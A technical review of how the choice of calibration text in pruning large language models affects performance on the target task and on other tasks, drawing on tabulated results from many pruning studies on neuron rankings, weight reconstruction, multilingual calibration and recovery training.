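In *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) found that a pruned BERT's performance on the pretraining task partly predicts how well it will learn other tasks. They therefore trained masks on Wikipedia text with a pretraining objective, keeping BERT's weights fixed. After fine-tuning on seven tasks, the resulting models did better overall than models from magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

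Both experiments removed individual weights and trained the pruned model on each target task, so they measured whether the surviving weights could learn the task. Neither shows how a structurally pruned language model would do on a new task without training. Structured pruning may also behave differently from removing individual weights. Chen and colleagues mention concurrent work that removed whole attention heads and feed-forward layers from BERT, in which "good" and "bad" choices of what to remove led to comparable performance.

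### What task data gains on its own task

The clearest evidence from large language models concerns the benefits of task data. Wang and colleagues measured these benefits with GISP, their global method for pruning attention heads and neurons. They pruned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from Llama 3, then tested it on GSM8K without retraining, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Before pruning, the model scored 73.54%.

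| Pruning ratio | GISP with C4 web text | GISP with GSM8K training problems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.25 | 67.93 |
| 30% | 14.33 | 50.80 |
| 40% | 5.46 | 31.84 |

At a 20% pruning ratio, the model keeps either 92% or 34% of its GSM8K score, depending on the calibration data. Web text is therefore a poor choice for preserving this model's mathematical ability, though researchers often treat it as neutral.

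In Wang and colleagues' experiments at a 20% ratio, the score of Wanda-sp, a local method, rises from 0% with C4 data to 29.19% with GSM8K data. This gain of 29 points, compared with GISP's 43, contradicts their statement that Wanda-sp gains little from GSM8K data. Even a local method evidently benefits from the activations that mathematical text produces.

The commonsense results fit Wang and colleagues' argument better. They pruned Llama-2-13B using either C4 or training questions from the seven commonsense tests, then averaged its scores on those tests. The unpruned model averaged 69.19%. OWL is a version of Wanda-sp that prunes some layers more than others.

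| Method | C4, 20% | Commonsense data, 20% | C4, 40% | Commonsense data, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp | 66.36 | 66.30 | 58.24 | 59.11 |
| OWL | 66.62 | 66.98 | 59.87 | 60.84 |
| FLAP | 66.15 | 65.00 | 61.73 | 59.89 |
| LLM-Pruner | 65.63 | 57.30 | 55.06 | 41.99 |
| GISP | 63.64 | 67.16 | 55.49 | 61.74 |

Using task data instead of C4 raises GISP's score by 3.5 points at the 20% pruning ratio and 6.3 at 40%. Part of that gain makes up for GISP's weak results with C4, where it trails all four other methods at 20% and three of them at 40%. Replacing the next-token loss with the margin between right and wrong answers raises GISP's scores to 67.61% at 20% and 63.34% at 40%. These are only 1.0 and 1.6 points above the best results any method achieves with C4.

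The gain also varies by task. At a 40% pruning ratio, scores rise by 14 points on BoolQ and 13 on the easier ARC questions, but fall by one point on PIQA.

LLM-Pruner does much worse with task data, which is surprising because it uses the gradient of the whole model's loss. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues gave every method the same commonsense calibration set, which includes wrong answers alongside the right ones so that GISP can compare them. If LLM-Pruner treated all the answers as ordinary text, it would also have protected units that help the model predict wrong answers.

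Wang and colleagues tested each task-calibrated model only on the tasks that supplied its calibration data, so these results don't measure any loss on other tasks. The model pruned with GSM8K could have lost most of its commonsense or factual knowledge without affecting the reported scores.

### What it costs on other tasks

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested how structured pruning for one task affects others. They used the training questions from one benchmark to choose a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers to remove, then tested the pruned model on eight benchmarks without retraining it. They scored each layer by the share of above-chance accuracy the model lost without it, counting any accuracy below chance as chance. After removing the layer with the lowest score, they rescored the remaining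 layers before removing the next.

Each row of the table is one pruned model, and bold marks its score on the benchmark that guided its pruning. MMLU prompts included five worked examples, and prompts for the other benchmarks included none.

| Calibration data | ARC-C | ARC-E | BoolQ | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | PIQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 53.2 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 44.8 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 65.1 |
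| ARC-C | **49.6** | 74.5 | 69.1 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 40.2 |
| ARC-E | 51.4 | **75.0** | 66.9 | 73.6 | 43.6 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 44.8 |
| BoolQ | 40.7 | 67.0 | **84.1** | 68.0 | 38.6 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 35.1 |
| HellaSwag | 44.5 | 62.5 | 65.8 | **71.5** | 44.2 | 73.5 | 64.7 | 42.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 45.8 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 66.9 | **44.0** | 75.2 | 65.9 | 50.5 |
| PIQA | 44.6 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 68.5 | 44.2 | **79.1** | 67.8 | 27.8 |
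| WinoGrande | 44.7 | 68.7 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 39.2 | 75.0 | **73.8** | 42.4 |
| MMLU | 40.6 | 62.5 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 35.0 | 71.5 | 69.3 | **63.0** |
| C4 | 36.7 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 33.8 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 28.5 |

On average, the task-pruned models keep 93% of the dense model's margin over guessing on their own benchmark and 70% on the other seven. The loss is largest on MMLU. The model pruned with MMLU questions keeps 95% of the margin on that test, while the other seven models keep an average of 39%, and the one pruned with PIQA keeps almost none.

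Accuracy on BoolQ also depends heavily on which task the model was pruned for. The model pruned for BoolQ beats the dense model, but the one pruned for PIQA scores 48.6%, well below the 62% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that BoolQ's yes/no format may be unusually sensitive to pruning, which would also fit BoolQ's large gain in the GISP experiment.

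Pruning for one task can harm another far more than the reverse. Pruning for PIQA ruins accuracy on MMLU, but a model pruned for MMLU still scores 71.5% on PIQA. Pruning can preserve accuracy on some benchmarks without using their data. For example, pruning with either set of ARC questions preserves accuracy on HellaSwag better than pruning with HellaSwag itself. This also shows that removing one layer at a time doesn't always find the best combination of layers to remove.

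The 30% loss on other tasks is about the same as the loss from a standard pruning method. Hinostroza and colleagues also pruned Llama-3-8B by cosine similarity, using C4 text, and that model averaged 59.7% over the eight tests. The task-pruned models average 59.3% on the tasks that didn't guide their pruning. Specialising therefore adds little to the average loss here, although it makes failures on particular tests more likely.

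Calibrating the accuracy-based score on C4, a broad text dataset, gives an average of 50.2%, lower than calibrating it on any of the eight benchmarks. This may be partly because "accuracy" on C4 means how often the model predicts the last token of a text, whereas on the benchmarks it means how often the model chooses the right answer. The cosine-similarity score doesn't depend on answers, and its average stays near 60% whichever dataset is used for calibration.

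Hinostroza and colleagues also retrained pruned models on each target task's training data, as Chen and colleagues had done with BERT. Before retraining, choosing layers by task accuracy gave scores 8 points higher on average than choosing them by cosine similarity. After retraining, the difference was 0.6 points. Tests of transfer that include retraining can therefore hide most of the difference a zero-shot user would notice.

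### Maths, code and general text

Those eight benchmarks are all multiple choice, so they can't show what happens to calculation or programming. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) test both in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, but with unstructured pruning. They removed 60% of the weights from two models with SparseGPT, which adjusts the surviving weights, and did no further training. Their "general" group combines TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with two versions of a test that asks for the last word of a passage. MetaMath is a collection of worked maths problems. The table gives the percentage of the dense model's score that remains.

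| Model | Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| | GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 |
| | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | C4 | 75.8 | 92.6 | 6.3 | 25.8 |
| | GSM8K | 63.5 | 91.2 | 24.8 | 69.0 |
| | MetaMath | 54.2 | 88.8 | 39.2 | 79.2 |

Replacing C4 with MetaMath lowers Llama's general score by 14.5 percentage points and Qwen's by 21.5, but both models keep far more of their mathematical ability and, less predictably, more of their programming ability. C4 looks specialised in this comparison, since it protects general language use while Llama loses almost all of its programming ability.

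The scores in the commonsense column hardly change, so someone who tested only commonsense would conclude that the calibration text makes little difference. These raw ratios also include credit for guessing on commonsense tasks, but not on code.

The maths group includes GSM8K, so part of the gain could be specific to that kind of question. Xu and colleagues checked this with benchmarks they had not used for calibration. On these, Llama pruned with GSM8K kept 84.5% of its maths score but only 7.0% of its code score. Qwen kept 88.6% and 27.2%, respectively.

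Gains on some tasks and losses on others can cancel out in an average. With Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged, Llama's average over the four groups varied by less than one point when the calibration data came from C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K or MetaMath, but its general and code scores each varied by about seven points. The effect was smaller with Wanda than with SparseGPT, which suggests that some of the specialisation with SparseGPT comes from adjusting the remaining weights, although Xu and colleagues don't test this separately.

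The choice of calibration text affects some abilities more than others. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) compares accuracy on 24 datasets, averaged over three pruning methods and two levels of sparsity. The choice of text had especially large effects on accuracy on the easier ARC questions and on two datasets that test classifying reviews as positive or negative.

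### Models specialised on purpose

When users want a specialist model, pruning can aim to limit what the model loses on other tasks. *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) introduces D-Pruner, an unstructured method for healthcare and legal models. D-Pruner estimates each weight's general importance from open-domain text, then uses these estimates to add a penalty to the training loss for losing generality while adapting to the domain. It scores the weights with this combined loss. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler method that calculates separate scores from general and task-specific text, merges them, and removes the lowest-scoring weights.

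Comparisons between specialised models can depend heavily on how researchers run the competing methods. The D-Pruner paper reports that after LLM-Pruner removed half of LLaMA-2-7B, the model had a perplexity of 44.56 on healthcare text and 215.13 on legal text. *All-in-One Tuning and Structural Pruning for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2024) reports 13.67 and 7.97 for the same method, model and sparsity. The legal figures differ 27-fold, which is enough to change which method looks best. The 2024 paper suggests that a different way of calculating the loss and different fine-tuning settings may explain the discrepancy.

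Cus-Prun, a structured method from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, describes a specialist by its language, domain and task. For a German medical question-answering model, it would use three collections of text:

- German text from many domains and tasks
- medical text in many languages and for many tasks
- question answering in many languages and domains

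Cus-Prun measures how much removing each neuron (here, a row or column of any attention or feed-forward matrix) changes its layer's output on each document. It deletes a neuron only if the effect is small across all three collections.

Zhao and colleagues removed 25% of each of four models this way, without retraining. The first three result columns show scores on general tests, averaged over several specialised models. The last three show average scores on the specialised models' own tests, which Zhao and colleagues group by whether they vary the language, domain or task. Each cell gives the dense score, then the pruned score.

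| Model | ARC-C | GSM8K | MMLU | Target languages | Target domains | Target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.7 → 62.4 | 58.3 → 37.0 | 63.1 → 54.7 | 46.7 → 38.9 | 59.8 → 53.2 | 57.0 → 52.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 82.6 → 67.5 | 68.5 → 43.4 | 50.4 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 34.3 | 60.8 → 56.0 | 56.4 → 50.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 → 48.3 | 31.4 → 20.8 | 53.4 → 50.0 | 29.2 → 24.3 | 38.0 → 33.1 | 40.6 → 38.0 |
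| Llama-3-70B | 84.1 → 68.4 | 82.7 → 53.2 | 78.8 → 66.6 | 61.6 → 48.7 | 76.8 → 70.3 | 61.1 → 57.9 |

The pruned models keep 79–95% of their raw scores on the target tests. Outside the target, they still keep 74–88% of their margin over guessing on MMLU. GSM8K scores fall furthest, to about 64% of the unpruned model's score in every case.

The drop in multi-step maths scores outside the target language may have little to do with specialising, because scores fall about as much within it. The target-language tests include MGSM, a multilingual version of the same maths problems, and the models keep only 62–73% of their scores on it.

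Cus-Prun's calibration data probably explains why its specialised models stay so general. Each of the three collections fixes one characteristic and varies the other two, so together they cover many languages, subjects and tasks. Cus-Prun keeps any neuron that matters for any of this text. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of narrow pruning than the benchmark-by-benchmark results from Hinostroza and colleagues.

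Cus-Prun's lead over its competitors is probably overstated. In the Cus-Prun paper, SliceGPT reduces Llama-3-8B to 24.2% on MMLU at a 25% pruning ratio, which is about chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues report 45.0% for SliceGPT on the same model and test at the same ratio, after calibrating it on a mixture of the eight benchmarks. Cus-Prun's 54.7% is still higher, but by about 10 points instead of 30.

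Zhao and colleagues also pruned Mistral-Nemo-12B into a Chinese medical model. It scores 48.7% on a Chinese medical exam, compared with 50.6% for the dense model, and averages 52.4% on the general tests. It is unclear how much general ability the pruned model kept, because the paper gives two different general averages for the dense model, 59.3% and 67.2%. The pruned model's average is 88% of the first figure and 78% of the second.

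Cus-Prun removed 45% of Llama-3-8B's parameters, using layer removal as well to reach this higher ratio. MMLU fell from 63.1% to 48.4%, and the average on three specialised tests fell from 59.7% to 50.6%. The model kept 61% of its MMLU margin over guessing, whereas SlimGPT and FLAP left LLaMA-2-7B with only about a third of its margin at a 20% ratio. Among methods without retraining, only pruning with MMLU's own questions gives a comparable MMLU result at such a high ratio. Hinostroza and colleagues used those questions to remove half of Llama-3-8B's layers, and the model still scored 55.6% on MMLU. But when they pruned models in the same way for the two ARC tests and PIQA, each model lost most of its margin even on the benchmark it was pruned for.

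## Why does pruning for one task remove abilities needed for others?

Narrow data can do harm at three stages. When the method scores units for removal, narrow data can make units that other tasks depend on look useless. If the method then adjusts the remaining weights, it can fit them to one kind of text at the expense of others. Recovery training on narrow data can also overwrite abilities that survived the pruning.

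Deleting the wrong units is enough to cause severe damage. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama-3-8B for PIQA, without adjusting the remaining weights or retraining the model, it lost almost all of its margin on MMLU.

### Units that look unused

Most importance scores depend on how active a unit is on the calibration text. Wanda's scores use activations directly, and gradient-based scores depend on them because the gradient for a weight leaving a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activation. In a learned mask, the gradient for a neuron's gate is proportional to the neuron's output, so if that output is zero, only the size penalty acts on the gate and closes it. All these methods therefore treat a neuron that stays at zero throughout the calibration text as unimportant, whatever it does on other text.

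Suppose a layer has four neurons whose outgoing weights are equally large, so that their mean activations can serve as importance scores.

| Calibration data | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Task B | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Even mixture | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Pruning one neuron by task A's scores removes neuron 3. This lowers task A's total activation by only 0.1 out of 4.0, but it lowers task B's by 1.6 out of 3.8, or 42%. Pruning by the even mixture's scores removes neuron 4 instead, which lowers task A's total activation by 10% and task B's by 8%.

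When the method uses the mixture to remove two neurons, it deletes neurons 2 and 4, and task A loses 48% of its activation while task B loses 11%. It would have deleted the same pair using task B's scores alone. If 52% of the mixture had come from task A, the method would have deleted neuron 3 instead of neuron 2, which would have harmed task B. Broad data protects both tasks only while there are units left to remove that matter little to either.

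A neuron that is only rarely active can also be at risk of pruning. Suppose its activation is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise. Wanda's input norm is based on the sum of squares, so it is the same for this neuron as for one with a constant activation of 0.1. Yet the rarely active neuron could be essential for the few tokens that activate it.

### How much the rankings change

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, measured how the choice of text changes the ranking of feed-forward neurons. The median rank correlation was 0.98 between two samples from the same corpus, but 0.62 between WikiText2 and PTB, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

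They also calculated how far each neuron moved within its layer:

rank drift = |rank on corpus A − rank on corpus B| / (N − 1)

N is the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer with 11,008 neurons, a neuron that moves from rank 1,000 to rank 6,504 has a drift of 0.5. Some neurons changed rank sharply, while others barely changed.

When neuron scores from two corpora have a correlation of 0.62, a method can remove quite different neurons depending on which corpus it uses. If the scores were jointly normal, only about half of the lowest-scoring fifth of neurons on one corpus would also be in the lowest-scoring fifth on the other. With a correlation of 0.98, the overlap would be about nine-tenths.

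Only the calibration text changed, so this is causal evidence that it affects the ranking. It is less clear which feature of the text was responsible. The version of PTB that pruning researchers commonly use replaces numbers with the letter N and rare words with a placeholder, so part of the drift may come from formatting rather than subject matter.

Changing the calibration corpus also changes the pruned model's performance. When FLAP removed half of LLaMA2-7B, calibrating on WikiText2 gave a perplexity of 42.8 on WikiText2 and 152.5 on PTB, while calibrating on PTB gave 63.9 on WikiText2 and 119.6 on PTB. Average commonsense accuracy hardly differed, at 41.5% with WikiText2 calibration and 40.6% with PTB, so a large change in perplexity need not produce a large change in task scores.

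Liu and colleagues also combined the two corpora, which gives a rough test of the idea of slack. They removed half of the model with FANG, a method that reweights FLAP's scores. Using the combined set instead of WikiText2 alone improved perplexity on PTB from 154.2 to 114.2 but worsened it on WikiText2 from 36.3 to 42.9. We would expect this if the pruned model had too few neurons to handle both corpora well.

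Commonsense accuracy fell too, from 45.7% to 42.0%, but this drop is harder to interpret. The model calibrated on WikiText2 scored 61.6% on BoolQ, about what it would get by always answering "yes". If the combined model always answered "no" instead, the seven-test average would fall by 3.5 points, almost the whole drop, without any loss of ability. Liu and colleagues don't give its BoolQ score. With Wanda-sp, averaging each neuron's ranks on the two corpora raised accuracy from 39.4% to 42.0%, so the result also depends on the scoring method and how the corpora are combined.

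### How specialised are neurons?

Scoring neurons on narrow text does the most harm if different tasks depend on different neurons. If each neuron is used for many subjects, any one dataset is more likely to activate it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers' long-held view of neurons as poor units for understanding a model is largely mistaken. Anthropic (2023) had described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

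In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the causal effects of neurons by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

However, a neuron's function doesn't have to match a single benchmark or subject. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Gospel writer. Calibration text about computer security might therefore protect a neuron that is also useful for questions about the Bible. Calibration text about neither subject could lead a pruning method to delete the neuron and affect answers on both subjects.

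Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts. This could explain why a model can still work after losing some relevant neurons but fail when pruning removes many of them, although Shone and Dunlap didn't test pruned models.

Other work suggests that a model uses only a fraction of its neurons on any one token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that researchers extract by training a separate network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

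*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), compares 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, though the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

Such sparsity makes narrow calibration risky, because a neuron that matters for other text may rarely be active on the calibration text. The sparsity experiments chose a new set of neurons for every token, whereas pruning has to choose one set for all tokens, so they don't show that four-fifths of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model could be permanently deleted.

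Researchers can also mistake a pattern in one corpus for a neuron's general function. FANG groups neurons by the contexts they respond to. When Liu and colleagues changed the corpus, the average agreement between the old and new groups was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 means the groups are identical.

### Do pruned models lose the specialised neurons?

*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* tries to connect the loss of abilities to specialised neurons. For each task, the researchers take about ten texts and use the unpruned model to identify the words that matter most for the answer. They then find neurons that respond mainly to those words and compare these neurons' activations before and after unstructured pruning.

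The main example is a neuron in Llama-2-7B that responds to the word "badly" in a negative hotel review. After Wanda, calibrated on C4 text, sets half the model's weights to zero, the neuron's activation on that word falls from 0.2112 to 0.0084. The researchers suggest that this drop explains why sentiment classification gets worse.

One neuron is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers chose it because its original activation was high, and they don't compare it with unrelated neurons, which may have weakened just as much. They also don't restore its activation to see whether the model then classifies the review correctly.

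Results from the same paper contradict a simple version of the scoring explanation. If calibration data protected the neurons that a task uses, film reviews from the SST2 sentiment dataset should help a model classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With Wanda, they did the opposite:

| Model | Yelp accuracy with C4 | With PTB | With SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.60 | 96.90 | 50.00 |
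| Vicuna-7B | 95.22 | 92.22 | 53.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen2-7B | 89.90 | 82.66 | 50.11 |

Guessing would score about 50%, so calibrating on sentiment data destroyed all or nearly all of these models' ability to do the sentiment task. Besides detecting praise and complaint, a model has to read a long review and answer a question about it, and SST2's short extracts from film reviews may not activate the neurons needed for that.

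Switching neurons off shows what they do in an intact model, and changing the calibration text changes which neurons a method deletes. But none of these studies restores the deleted neurons to a pruned model to check whether a lost ability returns, so the claim that deleting specialised neurons causes the loss of particular abilities remains an inference.

### Weights that fit only the calibration text

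Reconstruction methods can also harm other tasks through the weights they keep. If ΔW is the total change to a layer's weights and X again holds its calibration inputs, the squared error in the layer's output is

‖ΔW X‖² = tr(ΔW XXᵀ ΔWᵀ)

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Now suppose that the calibration inputs have no component in some direction v, so that vᵀX = 0. For any column of numbers a, the change ΔW = a vᵀ gives

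ΔW X = a (vᵀX) = 0

The error is zero however large a is, so the method can distort the layer's response in direction v without penalty. But if an input x from another task has a component in that direction, the layer's output changes by a × (vᵀx).

For example, a row might have two weights, both equal to 1, whose inputs are always equal in the calibration text. Deleting the first weight and raising the second to 2 reproduces the calibration outputs exactly. On another task, the inputs might be 0 and 1, so the original row gives 1 but the adjusted row gives 2. Deleting the first weight without raising the second would have given the correct output, so the adjustment caused the error.

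Damping limits such changes. It adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ, which turns the penalty into

‖ΔW X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

Damping penalises large weight changes even in directions that the calibration text doesn't use. It also makes the matrix invertible when some directions are completely unused. But a typical amount of damping gives little protection. If λ is 1% of each diagonal entry in the example, the best value for the second weight is still 1.99. Making λ as large as the diagonal entries lowers the value to 1.5 but worsens the fit to the calibration text. Damping protects all unused directions equally, because the method has no information about which ones other tasks need.

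Completely unused directions are probably rare, because a calibration set usually contains about 262,000 tokens, while the widest input to a matrix in LLaMA-7B has 11,008 dimensions. Directions that the text barely uses are a more realistic problem. If inputs are a hundredth of their usual size in one direction, the same change to the weights in that direction adds only a ten-thousandth as much squared error to the matrix's output.

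*Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a closer fit to calibration text can make a pruned model worse. The researchers removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B with unstructured pruning, then adjusted the remaining weights using 256 extracts from C4. They first adjusted one block of layers at a time, then reduced the error further by adjusting overlapping pairs of blocks together. The table shows the effect of the second step.

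| Pruning method | Error on calibration text | Error on WikiText2 | Mean perplexity on three corpora | Mean zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 0.48 → 0.37 | 2.30 → 2.53 | 8.86 → 8.99 | 54.94 → 55.07 |
| Wanda | 0.51 → 0.38 | 2.23 → 2.48 | 8.83 → 9.18 | 56.22 → 55.94 |
| Weight size | 0.63 → 0.46 | 2.42 → 2.55 | 9.14 → 9.27 | 54.65 → 53.85 |

The error on the calibration text falls by about a quarter in each case, while the error on WikiText2 and the mean perplexity both rise. Zero-shot accuracy suffers little, and SparseGPT's score rises slightly. OPT-125M, a much smaller model, shows no overfitting, since its error falls on both sets of text.

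This is causal evidence of overfitting, but not necessarily of specialisation. Perplexity also rose on C4 text outside the calibration set, from 8.55 to 8.71 with SparseGPT, so the adjusted weights had fitted the calibration extracts too closely. More C4 text might fix this, but it wouldn't help with an ability that predicting web text rarely requires.

Reducing the calibration error is not harmful in itself. With Wanda, the earlier adjustments cut it from 3.56 to 0.51, lowered mean perplexity from 9.77 to 8.83 and raised accuracy by two points.

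### Keeping a language but losing knowledge

With multilingual models, researchers can change the language of the calibration text while testing the same abilities. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning* (2026), Kurz, Chen and colleagues calibrated on seven languages in turn. They used unstructured pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT to remove half the weights from Llama 3 and Aya 23, a model built for multilingual use, and did no retraining.

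Calibrating on the target language consistently gave the lowest perplexity in that language, but its effect on other abilities was much less reliable. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Aya model pruned with Wanda. Belebele is a four-option reading comprehension test that uses the same passages and questions in every language.

| Test language | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, target-language calibration | Perplexity, English calibration | Belebele, dense | Belebele, target-language calibration | Belebele, English calibration |
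|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 8.2 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| German | 10.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Spanish | 12.6 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 82.3 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 76.3 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Chinese | 14.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

Calibrating on Arabic preserves Arabic perplexity much better than calibrating on English, but Arabic reading comprehension is no better. The same is true of the other languages, where the differences on Belebele are well within the margins of error of about 2.5 points.

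Target-language text helped somewhat across the full set of tasks. It gave the best score in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23, compared with the 14% or so expected if the choice among the seven calibration languages made no difference. Kurz and colleagues are right that target-language text doesn't guarantee the best score, but it is better than picking a language at random.

Calibrating on German text did little to protect factual knowledge in German. On MKQA, which asks questions without a passage to read, the dense 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 27.0 in German. After pruning with SparseGPT, it scored 10.3 with German calibration and 10.4 with Chinese. Ordinary German web text keeps the model's German more fluent, but seems to draw on too little of the knowledge that the questions require.

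Kurz and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's internal representations. They averaged the activations for each of six languages over 900 parallel passages, then used the differences between the averages to define a language-specific part of the representations, and called the rest language-agnostic. Calibrating on the target language reduced the damage from pruning to the language-specific part, but the language-agnostic part changed by about the same amount whatever the calibration language.

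This explanation fits the test results, but the link to knowledge and reasoning is an inference. Six averages can differ from one another in at most five directions, so the "language-agnostic" part covers almost all of the model's 4,096 hidden dimensions and probably includes much besides knowledge and reasoning. The researchers didn't restore this part in the pruned model to see whether its scores improved.

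Kurz and colleagues measured how evenly each neuron's activity was spread across languages. In the dense Llama 3, the neurons most specific to German fired rarely but had large outputs. After pruning with German text, the average size of these outputs stayed about the same, but how often the neurons fired changed more than it did for neurons that served all languages. Even calibration in the target language therefore did not preserve the behaviour of that language's specialised neurons, and ordinary scores could easily miss the change.

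Adjusting the weights that survive pruning may also fit them more closely to the calibration language. Switching from English to Arabic calibration lowered Llama 3's Arabic perplexity from 44.5 to 30.1 with Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and from 39.8 to 19.1 with SparseGPT, which adjusts them. The larger gain with SparseGPT is consistent with this explanation, but the two methods also remove different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjustment.

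Lower perplexity again did not always mean better answers. With English calibration, SparseGPT gave Llama 3 a lower English perplexity than Wanda did (14.9 against 16.5) but a lower English Belebele score (60.5% against 69.5%). With Aya, SparseGPT was better on both measures. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the dense model scored only 42.1% in English, lower than every pruned version, which suggests that it had trouble with the test format.

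When Llama 3 was pruned with SparseGPT, calibrating on a mixture of all seven languages preserved performance in the target language better, on average, than calibrating on the same amount of text in that language alone. The average Belebele score over six languages was 53.3% with the mixture and 47.9% with target-language text. Text in several languages may help SparseGPT identify weights that matter in all of them.

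### Forgetting during retraining

Recovery training on narrow data can do further damage because its loss contains no term for other abilities. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. After a small training step on task A with learning rate η,

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Suppose the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B are (1, 0.5) and (−0.8, 0.2). Their dot product is −0.7, so one gradient step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss on A by about 0.125 but raises the loss on B by about 0.07. When the dot product is positive, a small step on A also lowers the loss on B.

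Pruning may make such conflicts more common because fewer weights have to support the same abilities, but this is hard to confirm from existing pruning results. For example, some of Choi and colleagues' pruned tool-calling models did poorly on multi-step tasks after retraining on single requests. The retraining may have caused the losses, or it may only have failed to repair damage from pruning. Testing the models before and after retraining would help to separate these explanations, as would giving the dense model the same training.

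*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about how forgetting might happen. It compares the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and finds that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had learned in pretraining. Narrow training could therefore interfere with other abilities by changing when or how strongly existing neurons fire.

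One study examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A pruned model might likewise keep some abilities that it seems to forget during recovery training. But unlearning methods suppress knowledge on purpose, so accidental forgetting may work differently.

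## When does narrow calibration data do little harm, or even help?

Bandari and colleagues found that calibrating on arithmetic problems was neither the best way to preserve arithmetic nor a poor choice for everything else, so calibration data did not simply protect whatever it resembled. They used Wanda to set half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B to zero (unstructured pruning), calibrating on either broad corpora or one of nine narrow datasets. They then tested each pruned model on all nine tasks, with solved examples in the prompt.

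Three of the datasets (GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS) contain school arithmetic problems. Another three (e-SNLI and two versions of ANLI) contain questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The last three are CommonsenseQA, RACE and WinoGrande. The table shows average accuracy on each group for some of the calibration texts, including the Pile, a broad mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

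| Calibration text | Arithmetic | Sentence inference | Commonsense and reading | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 29.7 | 47.1 | 59.4 | 45.4 |
| C4 | 21.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| The Pile | 23.1 | 41.3 | 50.2 | 38.2 |
| SVAMP | 22.1 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 40.6 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| MAWPS | 21.8 | 40.9 | 49.6 | 37.4 |
| e-SNLI | 17.2 | 41.1 | 49.6 | 36.0 |
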